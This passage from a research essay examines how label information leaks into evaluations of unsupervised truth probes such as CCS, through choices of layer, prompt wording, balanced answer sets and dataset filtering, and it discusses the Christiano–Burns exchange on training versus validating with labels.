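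Using labels to choose the layer can help a criterion even more. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems, and Ying and colleagues chose theirs by performance across their five kinds of truth. Mallen and colleagues took the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's excess. Other researchers maximised the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, which resembles a clustering index but needs labels to define the classes. These rules all favour layers where truth is easy to read. At such layers, truth is more likely to be the most prominent feature, so choosing by prominence, stability or consensus is more likely to succeed. Picking the best layer also raises accuracy slightly by chance. If 32 layers held no information and their results were independent, the best layer, with the better sign, would still score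 about 56% on 400 questions.

Balancing correct and incorrect answers helps criteria that reward variance, because an uneven mix shrinks the variance along the truth direction. For their maths data, Canavan and colleagues kept only problems for which they had one correct and one incorrect solution. This balances the answers but also removes problems that the models generating the solutions always or never solved, so the remaining problems may be more uniform in difficulty than those in a real dataset.

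A test can also exclude the datasets on which a criterion would struggle. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger kept only datasets where a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. That is reasonable for studying how CCS finds truth, but it guarantees that a good probe exists. In practice, none of the candidates may be good, and a useful criterion should then reject them all. Tests on datasets that have a good probe can't measure how often a criterion would select a bad one when it should reject every candidate.

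Even the choice of prompt can depend on labels. To show that CCS needs little data, Burns and colleagues trained it on as few as one contrast pair, but they used the wording on which direct prompting had been most accurate, and measuring that accuracy requires labels.

Each of these choices takes little information by itself. Fixing the sign takes one bit, choosing one of 32 layers takes up to five, and choosing one of nine wordings takes up to about three. Making all three choices with labels could use about nine bits, nearly as many as the ten that Burns allowed for the whole remaining choice. It would be fairer to make these choices on a separate set of easy questions and report how many labels were used.

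### Whether to train or validate with labels

In a 2022 exchange, Christiano and Burns discussed what roles labels and consistency should each play. Christiano thought unsupervised methods were mostly useful for validation, since adding whatever labels one has can only make a method more likely to work. But if a method needs the labels to perform well, one should probably assume it is overfitting. Christiano was unsure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels, do the reverse, or do something else.

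Burns largely agreed about validation but doubted the second arrangement. Burns thought it would add little information if a supervised probe turned out to be consistent in ways researchers could check.

The first arrangement needs fewer labels. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labelling of 116 questions, so a perfect score on its training labels means little. Once consistency has narrowed the options to 1,024 candidates, 116 labels are enough to choose among them, provided d is at least 0.1 and the right probe makes no errors. However, results on the quirky models favour the second arrangement, because probes trained on easy labels closed 75% of the gap and CCS closed only 54%.

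Burns's doubt seems justified when selecting a probe but not when rejecting one. A supervised probe for expert opinion would pass any negation test, so passing is little evidence that a probe tracks truth. But failing can be very informative, as it would have been for Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes, which misjudged most negated scientific statements. A user can run a negation test directly on the hard questions, which have no labels.

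Canavan and colleagues tried one version of Christiano's third option, training a probe on both the CCS loss and easy labels. The labels came from the "larger than" comparisons. Adding more easy datasets made little difference in preliminary tests of supervised probes. The combined training did not reliably solve the problems caused by prominent rival features, unbalanced training sets or questions without answers.
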